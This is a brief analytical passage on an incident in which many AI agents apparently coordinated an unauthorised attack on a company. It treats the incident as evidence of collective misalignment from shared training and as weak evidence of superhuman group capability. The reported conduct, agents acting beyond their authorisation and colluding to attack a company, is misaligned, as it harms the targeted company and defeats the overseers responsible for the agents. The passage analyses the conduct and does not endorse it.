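The incident is direct evidence of collective misalignment, because a large group of artificial agents worked together towards something that the people responsible for them had not authorised. Fear of prison gives a company's employees a reason to refuse, but it doesn't apply to agents, so only their training and outside controls could have restrained them. The number who took part is less surprising than it would be for people, because agents with the same training are likely to respond to a situation in the same way. Their participation may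 reflect one shared tendency rather than hundreds of separate decisions. We can't tell from a single incident how common such tendencies are.

A successful attack on a company by a group of AI agents is weak evidence of superhuman power. Small groups of human criminals regularly break into companies, so such an attack is likely whether or not agents can form a far more powerful optimiser. Stronger evidence would be a group of agents that achieved something neither its best member nor the best human teams could achieve with the same time and resources, and that kept succeeding while capable people tried to stop it.
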